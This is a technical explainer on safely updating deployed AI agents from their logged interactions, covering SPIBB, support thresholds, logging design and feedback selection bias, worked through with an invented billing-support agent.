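# Safe updating of deployed AI agents from their own logged interactions

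## What is updated, from which data, and what counts as safe

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as answering customers, booking travel, editing code or searching a database. Most current agents combine a large language model, which is a neural network trained on text, with software that lets the model call tools and keep notes. Once a developer deploys an agent, its logs record what it faced in each conversation, what it did and what happened next. Developers can use these logs to improve the agent. But the logs cover only the actions the current agent chose, so a developer who relies on them to change the agent may release a worse version and not find out until weeks later.

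Safe updating means changing a deployed agent based on its logged interactions while limiting the chance of a loss in performance. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) explains why safety matters in practice. Developers often cannot quickly patch software that runs on many separate devices, and decisions in crop management or clinical trials may take years to show results, so a bad update can do damage for a long time before anyone withdraws it.

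### An example: billing complaints

An invented support agent handles billing complaints for a telephone company. This example covers one kind of complaint, in which a customer disputes a charge on the latest bill. The situation (called the "state" in the technical literature) is the complaint plus what the agent can see of the account. The agent has three possible actions: it can explain the charge, give a credit, or escalate the case to a human colleague. Its policy is the rule, usually with probabilities, by which it chooses among them. Under its current policy, the agent explains the charge in 69% of cases, gives a credit in 30% and escalates in 1%. This is the baseline policy. It produced the logs, and the developer will judge any change against it.

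The developer also needs a reward, a number that measures how well a case went. Here the reward is 1 if the case stays closed for a week and 0 otherwise. The table shows 1,000 logged cases. Its last column gives the rates one would see with unlimited data, which the developer does not know.

| Action | Share of cases | Logged cases | Stayed closed | Logged success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
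| Explain the charge | 69% | 690 | 414 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Give a credit | 30% | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Escalate | 1% | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

In all, 633 of the 1,000 cases stayed closed, which almost matches the baseline's true average of about 0.63. Support, the amount of logged evidence for an action in a situation, differs sharply from row to row. A success rate measured on 690 cases is typically off from the true rate by about 0.02, while one measured on ten escalations is typically off by about 0.16.

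### Single decisions and sequences

In the example, the agent makes one decision per complaint and then receives a reward. But much of what agents do takes a sequence of decisions. The support agent might ask for an invoice number, look up the account, find a duplicate charge and then offer a credit. Whether the customer is still patient at the fourth step depends on the first three.

The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent finds itself in a situation and picks an action. It receives a reward, and chance determines the next situation, with odds that depend only on the present situation and the action. Formally an MDP consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a reward function, the transition probabilities, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The performance of a policy π in an environment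 M is its expected return, the average over many runs of the discounted rewards:

ρ(π, M) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Laroche and colleagues note that researchers often interpret 1/(1 − γ) as a planning horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. Their experiments use γ = 0.95, which gives 20 steps. In the one-step complaint, the return is the reward, so the baseline's performance is its success rate, 0.63.

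The Markov assumption is that the present situation contains everything in the past that bears on the future. For a conversation, that means at least the whole transcript so far, and even then the agent cannot see whether the customer has already decided to leave. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore extend the model to processes that the agent only partly observes, which they consider the common case in real deployments.

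Dialogue otherwise fits the framework, and it was one of the cases that motivated learning from records. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a shop's chat agent that tries to persuade visitors to buy. Trial and error on live customers is expensive, but the shop can record the conversations its human staff already have.

### What an update can change

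A language-model agent's policy has two parts, and a developer can change either. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe them as the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and a persistent store of tools, code, memories and structured knowledge. The store and the prompts together form the harness, which is everything around the model that a developer can change without retraining it. To make the support agent give more credits, the developer could retrain the model on successful cases or add an instruction saying that small disputed charges merit a credit. Either change produces new probabilities for the same three actions, so both count as a new policy when judging the update.

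Lin and colleagues prefer to update mainly the harness. Changes to weights, they argue, are opaque, hard to govern, and risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. They also criticise harness updates that only accumulate notes, because the memory fills with unverified text and each addition helps less. In their example, an agent that computes response times from server records breaks when someone renames a field. Retraining would entangle this local fault with the model's general behaviour, whereas repairing the parser and adding a test to confirm that it works fixes only the fault. Every such change has to pass a gate, a test that decides whether a candidate update replaces the current version.

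This is a position paper, and its example favours its argument. A test can check whether a broken parser has been fixed, but whether customers with disputed charges would do better with more credits is a statistical question that no software test settles. Harness changes can also do harm even though the model stays fixed. Qi and colleagues warn that edits to prompts, memories and tools can remove safety behaviour that used to work while leaving the agent as competent as before.

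### Why a fixed log misleads a learner

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a static log, with no further trials. Levine and colleagues attribute its difficulty to "what if" questions. A new policy must act differently from the baseline to beat it, yet the log records outcomes only for what the baseline did. If the support agent never offered a payment plan, the developer cannot learn from its logs how customers would respond to one.

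Having only a few logged examples of an action can lead to a worse update than having none. Suppose a learning algorithm estimates each action's value by its logged success rate and always takes the action with the highest estimate. It will choose escalation, which has a logged success rate of 0.90, and send every disputed charge to a human colleague. The true success rate of doing so is 0.55, which is 0.08 below the baseline.

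Nine successes in ten was a lucky run, since a true success rate of 0.55 produces nine or more successes in only about 2.3% of samples of ten. But a real agent handles many kinds of complaint. If there were 100 kinds, each with ten logged escalations and the same true rate, the chance that at least one showed nine or ten successes would be about 90%. An algorithm that always takes the highest estimate would pick exactly those lucky runs. An agent that learns live corrects this mistake, because it keeps escalating, sees 55% of the escalations succeed, and lowers its estimate. A fixed log contains no further escalations, so the estimate stays too high.

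The error also spreads through sequences of actions. Many algorithms score an early action partly by the estimated value of the best action available afterwards, so an inflated estimate late in a conversation raises the scores of the actions that lead to it. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which the policy's actual return first rose, then fell sharply as training on the same data continued. They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting because more data did not generally prevent the fall.

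Another result in the tutorial shows that training from a log can go wrong even without noisy rewards. Suppose the log labeled every situation in it with the best action, and a policy trained on those labels erred with probability ε per step in situations like the logged ones. Over H steps, the best general bound on its mistakes still grows as H²ε, because one mistake can take the agent into situations the log does not cover, where nothing limits its error rate. The bound would grow only as Hε if the developer could run the new policy and collect labels for the situations it actually reaches. For 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the bounds are 4 mistakes and 0.2 mistakes, ignoring a constant. These are worst-case bounds, and results can be better in practice. The tutorial cites a robot that learned to grasp effectively from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further live practice still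 improved it considerably.

### The safety criterion

Since no method can remove the uncertainty, a developer has to decide how much risk of a worse agent is acceptable. Safe policy improvement puts two numbers on that decision: with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy performs no worse than the baseline minus a margin ζ. Laroche and colleagues start from a version in which the probability runs over environments, each weighted by how well it fits the log D:

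P( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the baseline. Leaving the agent unchanged always meets the condition, so the goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected performance among those that satisfy it.

The choice of δ can change which policies pass, as the support agent shows. Suppose ζ is 0.02, δ is 0.05, and the developer starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Always giving a credit passes easily because the log has 300 cases of it. Always escalating also passes, because after nine successes in ten cases the developer should put only about a 3.5% probability on its falling more than 0.02 short of the baseline. The criterion then picks always escalating, which has higher expected performance than always giving a credit but will in fact do worse. This is consistent with the criterion, which allows a bad choice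 with probability up to δ, and this log is an unlucky one. At δ = 0.01, always escalating fails and always giving a credit still passes. Practical methods also require a minimum number of cases. Laroche and colleagues' algorithm, for example, copies the baseline's probabilities wherever the log has too few.

Other methods instead treat the true environment as fixed and the log as random. They bound how often, over all the logs the baseline might have produced in that environment, the procedure would approve a policy that is too poor. This bound does not depend on the developer's starting assumptions about success rates, but it describes the procedure over many possible logs, whereas the formula above applies to the one log in hand.

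### What the criterion leaves open

Laroche and colleagues note that "safety" has several meanings in reinforcement learning, including being able to interrupt an agent and avoiding harm while it explores. Their definition covers only the risk that comes from not knowing the environment, and they define performance as average return.

Rare severe harm therefore barely affects the average. Suppose a new policy raises the share of closed cases from 0.63 to 0.70 but, once in 10,000 cases, sends one customer's bank details to another. With rewards between 0 and 1, that event can lower the average by at most 0.0001, and a log of 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of containing one. The average can also rise while results get worse for one group of customers, such as those who write in a second language. Qi and colleagues describe a formulation that treats harm separately, in which the developer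 maximises expected return subject to caps on other costs. Their proposed release tests also cap the rate of catastrophic events, for example at 0.1%. The criterion does not imply such a cap, so the developer has to add one.

The criterion also takes the reward as given, though a case may stay closed because the customer gave up. In the example, always giving a credit looks like the best supported improvement partly because the reward leaves out what credits cost the company. Even a perfect guarantee on that reward would therefore only guarantee generous refunds. The formula also compares both policies in the same environment M. If customers hear that the agent gives credits freely and start to dispute more charges, the new policy has changed the environment. Logs from the old policy do not show this performative response.

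### How things stand in 2026

For updates learned from logged interactions, Qi and colleagues recommend conservative safe policy improvement, calling it "a principled way to avoid degrading a baseline policy under uncertainty". They also recommend more familiar engineering practices: requiring every new version to pass tests built from past failures, releasing to a small share of traffic with automatic rollback, and keeping version records for prompts and tools as well as models. They note that this caution slows improvement, so they suggest strict gates for agents with high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants.

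There is little evidence that the recommendation applies to language-model agents. Its only reference is the 2019 paper by Laroche and colleagues, whose experiments used a five-by-five grid world, randomly generated MDPs and a simulated navigation task, none of which involves a language model, a customer or a tool.

More recent research on language agents does keep the current version by default. *NLPG* (2026), for instance, describes a system that diagnoses completed records, drafts corrections to the agent's written instructions, filters out unsafe or overlong ones, and merges the rest into a candidate, which takes effect only if it passes a selection step. The score that ranks the corrections combines, among other things, the weight of the failures and a critic model's confidence. The paper explicitly does not treat this score as a causal estimate of how much a correction helps.

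A single search of research preprints from June 2025 onward found no deployed language-model agent whose developer updates it under the safety criterion. The search did not cover company pages or the news, so it would have missed a deployment described only there. Learning from production data does happen, though, for example at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

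## Preparing the logs: what to record and where they can support a change

A transcript is enough for a manager who wants to investigate one complaint. A developer who wants to change the agent's policy needs more, and some of it has to go into the log at the moment of the decision because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. For the support agent, the record of one complaint would look like this:

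| Item | Example entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen action | Give a credit, 0.30 | Copying the baseline where evidence is thin, and reweighting cases to test another policy |
| Agent version | Model, prompt, tools and memory in use | Keeping cases from different policies apart, and rerunning the old agent |
| Full context | Transcript and account fields as the agent saw them | Comparing like cases with like |
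| Tool results | Account lookup found a duplicate charge | Telling a bad decision from a sound one made on wrong data |
| Outcome | Customer wrote again on day four | Computing the reward, or a different reward later |
| Missing feedback | Customer gave no rating | Estimating who rates and who stays silent |

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes Decision Service, an open-source system that follows this timing. The component that picks an action logs the decision immediately, and the system attaches the reward when it arrives, which for the support agent is a week later. A developer who assembled the whole record only then would find the credit already on the account, and could mistake it for a reason for the decision when it was a result.

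The version entry has to cover the harness as well as the model. If someone edits the prompt on Wednesday and credits become more common, the week's log mixes two policies, and probabilities estimated from the whole week won't be accurate for either one.

Missing context can bias an evaluation in ways that more data cannot fix. According to *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), the standard methods for evaluating a policy from logs assume that outcomes are unconfounded given the context, meaning that nothing outside the log influenced both the choice and the result. Suppose the support agent could see a loyalty flag that the log left out, and gave credits mostly to loyal customers, who rarely complain twice. Credits would then look more effective than they are.

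### Why the agent has to vary its choices

If an agent always takes the same action in a given situation, its logs contain no evidence about the alternatives. A language-model agent does this under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Overall totals can hide the problem. If the support agent credited every disputed charge under $20 and explained every larger one, the log would hold hundreds of credits and hundreds of explanations, but no credit for a large charge and no explanation for a small one.

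The remedy is to randomise a little. Suppose the developer raises the share of escalations from 1% to 5% and lowers the share of explanations by the same four percentage points. The agent's true average falls from 0.6295 to 0.6275, so about two fewer complaints in every 1,000 stay closed. But 1,000 cases now contain about 50 escalations, and the typical error in their success rate drops from 0.16 to 0.07. A 90% success rate by luck also becomes very unlikely, since the chance of 45 or more successes in 50 is below one in a million. Choosing the three actions equally often would yield about 333 escalations per 1,000 cases, but about 13 fewer complaints would stay closed.

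These losses are small because the three success rates are close together. The reward also doesn't count the time human colleagues spend on the extra cases. Some actions, such as sending a refund to an unverified account, are too dangerous to try at random, even rarely.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) works out how a firm should randomise its agent's actions when it wants to use the log to estimate the value of a different policy. If the firm knows nothing about the rewards or the policy it will later test, equal probabilities minimise the worst-case error. If it knows something about them, it should favour actions that the candidate policy is likely to take and that seem to succeed, while still sometimes taking the others. The paper's simulation had 10,000 possible recommendations and a target policy that chose among the ten best. When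 the logging policy chose among the ten with the highest noisy estimates, 1,000 observations gave about the same accuracy as 100,000 observations under equal probabilities. This gain depends on already having a rough idea of which actions are good. For firms that cannot deploy the ideal logging policy, the paper suggests "soft-greedy" policies, in which a single setting moves the agent between choosing at random and always choosing the apparent best action.

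In a language-model agent, the surrounding software can randomise decisions. For example, it can choose "give a credit" with probability 0.30, record that probability, and instruct the model to carry out the decision. Making the model's text more random would also vary the wording and leave the probability of the decision unknown.

### Counting support

In a small problem, the developer can measure support exactly by counting how often the log contains action a in situation x, written N(x, a). These counts shrink quickly as the description of the situation becomes more detailed. Ten types of charge, three kinds of customer history and two languages make 60 situations, so 300 credits average five per situation. Laroche and colleagues saw such low counts in their small grid world, where the baseline took some actions so rarely that even large logs held certain combinations only once or twice.

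Their simulated helicopter needed a different count, because its position and velocity vary continuously and almost never repeat exactly. They used a pseudo-count, which gives partial credit for similar situations:

Ñ(x, a) = Σ max(0, 1 − d(x, xᵢ)), summed over the logged cases i in which the action was a

Here d is the straight-line distance between two situations. A logged case in the identical situation counts as 1, a case at distance 0.4 counts as 0.6, and a case at distance 1 or more counts as 0. Three logged cases at distances 0, 0.4 and 3 therefore give a pseudo-count of 1.6. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) divides the distance by a constant d₀, so only cases closer than d₀ count. A larger d₀ produces more apparent support from the same log, so a minimum count chosen for one task is a poor guide for another.

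The method suits the helicopter because a small shift in position hardly changes how the helicopter responds to thrust. It compares situations by similarity but requires actions to match exactly, which is easy with nine thrust settings and almost impossible with free text. Among a thousand explanations of a phone bill, nearly every text will be different and have an exact count of one.

A developer could also measure similarity between replies, using numerical representations of text that place related passages close together. But "we have refunded the charge" and "we cannot refund the charge" share a topic and most of their words, and customers will react to them very differently. Before relying on this measure, the developer should check that cases it rates as similar ended in similar ways in the log.

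### Choosing the unit of action

How much support a log offers therefore depends on what counts as one action. For a language model, the smallest action is a single token, and the developer can log its probability exactly because the model computes it. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the reply has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. If a retrained model makes every token 2% more probable, the reply becomes about 52 times as probable, and if it makes every token 2% less probable, the reply becomes about 0.018 times as probable. *OTROPE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models from logs, avoids using reply probabilities because for long replies they can become vanishingly small and the ratios between two models can become highly unstable.

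Tool calls are shorter and repeat more often. But the agent's software may turn many different texts into the same call, and the call's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those texts. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the methods that need this probability score one standard wording of the action, because nobody can list every text that leads to it. The logged agent also used greedy decoding, so it never varied its choice, and the scores were only a stand-in for its actual probabilities.

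The support agent's three actions are decision types, the coarsest of these units. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) also used decision types for a deployed health coach in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. They left the coach's language model unchanged and described each turn by its tool (none, web search, code or email) and style (concise or detailed), giving eight combinations. Seven students used the coach for 350 turns.

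The estimates from those logs show how an average can hide harm. A policy of always using a tool scored highest on a combined reward, at 0.304 against 0.044 for never using one, but it lowered both the objective score and satisfaction for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The overall gain also depended on how the parts of the reward were weighted for users with different literacy. Always using a tool scored slightly below never using one on both unweighted objective results and satisfaction. With seven users in four groups, these figures are weak evidence about health coaching in general, but the support agent's average could hide similar harm if credits pleased most customers and confused a few.

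Grouping decisions by type also hides differences within each type. A $5 credit and a $50 credit both count as "give a credit". If the developer retrains the model and its explanations become curt, the 690 old explanations no longer show how customers will react to the new ones. Coarse counts are therefore safest when the update changes how often the agent takes each action but not how it carries out that action.

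### When nobody logged the probabilities

If the developer kept the old version and the full context, they can run the old agent many times on a logged case and count how often it chooses each action. Otherwise they have to estimate the baseline policy from the log. Simão and colleagues estimate the probability of action a in situation x as N(x, a)/N(x), where N(x, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in situation x and N(x) is the number of times the situation occurs. If a situation never appears in the log, they assign equal probability to every action.

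They then prove that a safe policy improvement method still works with the estimate, but with a wider margin. If the method guarantees a margin ζ when it knows the baseline, then with the estimated baseline the margin becomes

ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N )

and the allowed probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and δ′ is the risk the developer accepts for the estimation step. N is the number of complete runs in the log, so 1,000 steps from 20 long conversations count as 20. The extra term depends on the log, and no setting of the algorithm can remove it.

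For the support agent, with 1,000 one-step complaints and δ′ = 0.025, the extra margin is about 0.22, more than ten times the 0.02 that the developer was willing to lose. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 119,000 complaints. This worst-case bound is far too pessimistic here, because the estimated share of credits is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. The success rate for credits is only 0.10 higher than for explanations, so an error of that size changes the baseline's estimated performance by about 0.0015.

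The experiments suggest a milder loss as well, except when logs are small. On randomly generated problems with 50 situations, Laroche and colleagues' algorithm did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one, and its worst runs were about as good once the log held around 100 complete runs. The helicopter was harder, since its baseline had to come from a neural network that learned to imitate the logged actions or from pseudo-counts. Over 1,000 logs of each size, the new policy beat the true baseline this often:

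| Source of the baseline's probabilities | 3,000 logged steps | 10,000 logged steps |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 93% | 99% |
| Neural network | 58% | 97% |
| Pseudo-counts | 51% | 93% |

Another method, which uses no baseline and penalises rarely logged actions, succeeded on 0.6% of the small logs and 88% of the large ones. So an estimated baseline is much better than none, but with 3,000 steps, recording the true probabilities would have helped far more than any method of estimating them afterwards.

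Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate probabilities in the same way for their health coach. On average, their estimates differed from observed frequencies by 0.157 for the choice of tool and by 0.050 for the choice of style. An error of 0.157 is large for a method that divides by the estimated probabilities.

### Who gives feedback

The company can record the support agent's reward for every complaint because it can see whether the case stays closed. Many developers have only ratings, which come from a minority of users. Suppose that 633 of 1,000 customers are satisfied and 4% of them leave a rating, while 20% of the other 367 do. The company receives about 25 good ratings and 73 bad ones, so the agent appears to satisfy 26% of customers when it actually satisfies 63%. The company would receive the same ratings if only 26% were satisfied and every customer were equally likely to rate, so it can't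 distinguish the two cases from the ratings alone.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated this problem with a public set of model answers scored by GPT-4, of which 62.5% counted as good. With the scores hidden, simulated users in some topics were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad answer as on a good one. Averaging their ratings gave an estimate of 26.2% good answers. Sorting the answers by topic and reweighting each topic to its true size raised the estimate only to about 36%, since dissatisfied users were still over-represented within each topic.

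Their own method estimated 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. It worked because they assumed, from outside information, that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. Without such assumptions, the estimates were wrong by 22 to 33 percentage points. Morandi and Viswanathan say an operator can read both figures from an ordinary feedback dashboard, but a dashboard shows ratings per conversation, and converting those to response rates requires knowing how many users were satisfied. In the example above, the dashboard would show about three bad ratings for each good one, although dissatisfied customers were five times as likely to rate.

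The grouping step also discarded 49% of interactions because they fitted no topic. Even when the method worked, the typical interval was 40 points wide, too wide for a developer to detect a loss of 0.02. Developers can avoid this guesswork by having staff review a small random sample of conversations, whether or not the customer rated them.

Users also give feedback in conversation, for example by rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied this in two large public collections of chats. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training on praised answers would reinforce this compliance. The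 feedback was also hard to find automatically. On 108 hand-labelled conversations, a language model found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

Liu and colleagues then used negative feedback to write better answers and trained a model on them. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame such disappointing results on the evaluation. They used four methods to insert errors into good answers to 500 difficult prompts, then asked models to revise the answers with and without a simulated user's comment. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with the comment and 42.7% without it, while a larger model fixed 95.6% and 86.3%. On 1,000 real conversations, the small model's success rate was 53% with feedback and 26% without it,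 and the larger model's was 89% and 70%. Yet in the real conversations where only the revision that used the feedback fixed the problem, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the small one.

The result with inserted errors is convincing because the researchers knew what the error was. The evidence from real conversations is weaker, because a revision counted as successful if it addressed the user's comment, which favours the version that had read the comment. The automatic verdicts on these conversations also agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. The study measured revisions of single answers and did not train a model on them. An automatic filter judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. This matters for preparing logs, because treating one user's preference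 as a correction would make the agent worse for other users. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has stated a preference.

### What filtering changes

The clearest 2026 example of training on production feedback is *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which relies on logs instead of ratings. The logs come from a code completion tool at Tencent Cloud with more than 10,000 daily users. When the tool suggests code, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the user leaves that part of the file, the system takes whatever code is in the gap as the right answer. This assumes that programmers will fix bad suggestions before moving on because they are responsible for their code.

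Dong and colleagues used one language model to cut each piece of that raw code to the length of a single useful suggestion, and another to discard inconsistent, incorrect or unsafe examples. They kept only one example where the model should suggest nothing for every ten others. Such cases are common in practice, but including more of them made the model too reluctant to suggest anything. They also reduced the share of very short and very long completions and increased the share of medium ones.

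Training a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 such examples raised the share of suggestions that users accepted from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The share of all code that came from the tool rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the gain did not come simply from making fewer suggestions. Among users outside Tencent Cloud, acceptance rose from 25.01% to 37.55%. The internal result compares successive months in which the team kept changing its methods, so other changes may have contributed. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that a user's final code may be a quick workaround.

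After this much filtering, the examples no longer show how often each situation occurs or how often the old model succeeded. That is acceptable for training, but a developer who also wants to evaluate a new policy has to keep the unfiltered log. Even a simple filter has this effect on the support agent's log. If the developer kept only the 633 cases that stayed closed, explanations would make up 65% of the log, credits 33% and escalations 1.4%, and every action would appear to succeed. An agent trained to imitate that log would escalate about 40% more often than before, based on nine escalated cases that happened to stay closed.

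### Checking whether the logs can support an update

Before computing anything, the developer can check the logs against the change they have in mind:

1. List the actions that the update would make more or less common, and the situations in which it would do so.
2. Confirm that the baseline had a known, non-zero probability of taking each of those actions in each of those situations.
3. Confirm that the cases come from one version of the agent and that the outcome is known for all of them, or for a random sample.
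4. Count the cases for each action and require at least 100. The typical error of a success rate measured on 100 cases is at most 0.05, so about 95% of such measurements fall within 0.1 of the true rate.

The minimum of 100 is a rule of thumb, and a developer who needs finer distinctions should raise it. The support agent's software recorded the agent's probabilities, all 1,000 complaints come from one version, and each has a known outcome, so only the counts still need checking.

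| Action | Logged cases | Typical error | Enough support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the charge | 690 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Give a credit | 300 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Escalate | 10 | 0.16 | No |

The log can therefore support an update that moves complaints between explanations and credits, because the measured gap between them is 0.10, about three times its typical error. The log can't support any change in how often the agent escalates. That would need 90 more escalated cases, which would take about 9,000 further complaints at the current escalation rate of 1%. At a rate of 5%, it would take about 1,800, but roughly four complaints that would otherwise have stayed closed would be reopened.

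## Computing an update that keeps current behaviour where data is thin

The support agent's log holds enough cases to justify shifting complaints between explanations and credits, but too few to justify changing how often the agent escalates. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, optimises the policy where the log has enough cases and copies the baseline's probabilities everywhere else. "Bootstrapping" refers to this use of the baseline.

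### The algorithm

SPIBB needs the log, the baseline's probabilities and a threshold N_min, which is the number of logged cases an action needs before its share may change. It then works as follows:

1. Build an estimated model M̂ of the environment. The estimated reward of action a in situation x is the average logged reward. The estimated probability of moving on to situation x′ is N(x, a, x′)/N(x, a), the share of those cases in which x′ came next.
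2. Collect every pair (x, a) with fewer than N_min logged cases in a set B, the thin pairs.
3. Starting from the baseline, compute the value Q(x, a) of each action in the estimated model. This is the expected return from taking a in situation x and following the current policy afterwards.
4. In each situation, copy the baseline's probability for every thin action, and give all the remaining probability to the other action with the highest value.
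5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues prove that the process converges to the best policy in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline on B. It takes about as much computation as ordinary learning from a log, which always picks the action with the highest value, even when few cases support it.

With a threshold of 100, escalation is the support agent's only action with too little data, so SPIBB keeps it at 1%. Credits have a higher logged success rate than explanations, so they receive the other 99%. The estimated average success rate is 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.702. The true average is 0.6985 if customers do not react to the change of policy, compared with 0.6295 for the baseline. Ordinary learning would escalate every complaint, with an estimated average of 0.90 and a true average of 0.55.

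The result depends on the threshold, but only in jumps:

| Threshold | Thin actions | New policy | Estimated average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | None | Always escalate | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 11 to 300 | Escalate | Credit 99%, escalate 1% | 0.702 | 0.6985 |
| 301 or more | Credit and escalate, and above 690 also explain | Baseline unchanged | 0.633 | 0.6295 |

Laroche and colleagues used a threshold of 10 in some of their experiments. On this log, that threshold would send every complaint to a human colleague, because the ten escalations are just enough to meet it.

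Copying also stops inflated estimates from spreading backwards through a sequence. Suppose the agent first looks up the account and then faces the same three choices, with a discount of 0.95. Ordinary learning values the lookup at 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, although looking up the account and then escalating really yields 0.52. SPIBB values the lookup at 0.95 × 0.702 = 0.667, close to the 0.664 that its own policy really yields. The same calculation can train a neural network on logged steps, without a table of situations. The training target for each step is the logged reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, calculated with actions that have little data kept at their baseline shares.

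### Where the guarantee comes from

The true environment is unknown, so Laroche and colleagues consider every environment whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within a certain error of the logged estimates. The error for each state-action pair shrinks as its count grows, and they set it so that the true environment is among those considered with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy therefore meets the safety criterion if it falls short of the baseline by at most the margin ζ in all of these environments.

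The best policy in the estimated model would qualify if every state-action pair had enough logged cases, but a single rarely tried action breaks that condition. In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, some pair had so few cases that its error reached 2, the largest possible distance between two probability distributions, which made the resulting bound useless.

A policy that copies the baseline on pairs with little data doesn't need accurate value estimates for those pairs. In the support agent example, the escalation estimate is too high by 0.35. Both policies escalate equally often, so the error raises both estimated averages by 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035 and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The estimated gain is 0.702 − 0.633 = 0.069, the same as the true gain of 0.6985 − 0.6295 = 0.069.

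In a sequence of decisions, the proof uses a similar idea. It treats each thin action, taken with its baseline probability, as part of the environment. The choice left to the new policy is then a well-logged action followed by whatever the baseline does on thin pairs until the next free choice. Because the baseline produced the logs, they show how these longer stretches turn out. The theorem then gives the margin:

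ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N_min) · ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) ) − [ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)]

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| V_max | Largest possible size of a return | Doubling it doubles the first part |
| 1/(1 − γ) | Planning horizon | Doubling it doubles the first part, if V_max stays fixed |
| N_min | Threshold | Quadrupling it halves the first part |
| \|X\|\|A\| | Number of pairs whose estimates must all hold at once | Small, because of the logarithm |
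| 2^\|X\| | Number of possible sets of next situations | Grows with the number of situations |
| δ | Accepted probability of failure | Small, because of the logarithm |
| Difference in brackets | Estimated gain over the baseline | Reduces the margin directly |

The factor of 4 arises because the proof allows the estimated performance of each of the two policies to be wrong by up to 2V_max/(1 − γ) times the estimation error. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 would be enough, but they have not proved it.

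The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, bounded rewards, known baseline probabilities, and an environment that stays the same when the policy changes. It also assumes that the baseline produced the logs. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB without this last condition by collecting logs with a policy that chose actions at random. SPIBB still clearly beat the competing methods, but it was no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and logs of 20 runs or fewer.

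### What the guarantee is worth

The threshold that the theorem requires is enormous. Take 25 situations, four actions, a discount of 0.95 and returns no larger than 1, and ask for a margin of 0.1 with δ = 0.05. Leaving out the estimated gain, the formula becomes

N_min = (32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) = 1,280,000 × 25.6

which is about 33 million logged cases for each action whose share SPIBB may change. If the log covered all 100 pairs evenly, it would need more than three billion steps.

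Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 10 and 20. In the formula, these give margins of about 181 and 128 before subtracting the estimated gain. When returns lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so a guarantee of losing at most 128 is uninformative.

The support agent's problem is much easier, with one situation, one step and three actions. Even so, a threshold of 100 gives a margin of about 1.26 on a reward that cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would require a threshold of about 22,000, if the estimated gain stayed at 0.069. At the current rate of credits, reaching that threshold would take about 74,000 complaints.

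The formula is so loose because it allows for every estimate being wrong by its largest plausible error, at every step, in the least favourable direction. It still shows what increases the risk, such as longer sequences and lower thresholds. But a developer who runs SPIBB with a threshold of 20 has no proven protection of any practical size, so the case for the method rests on how it has performed in tests.

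### How the rule performed in experiments

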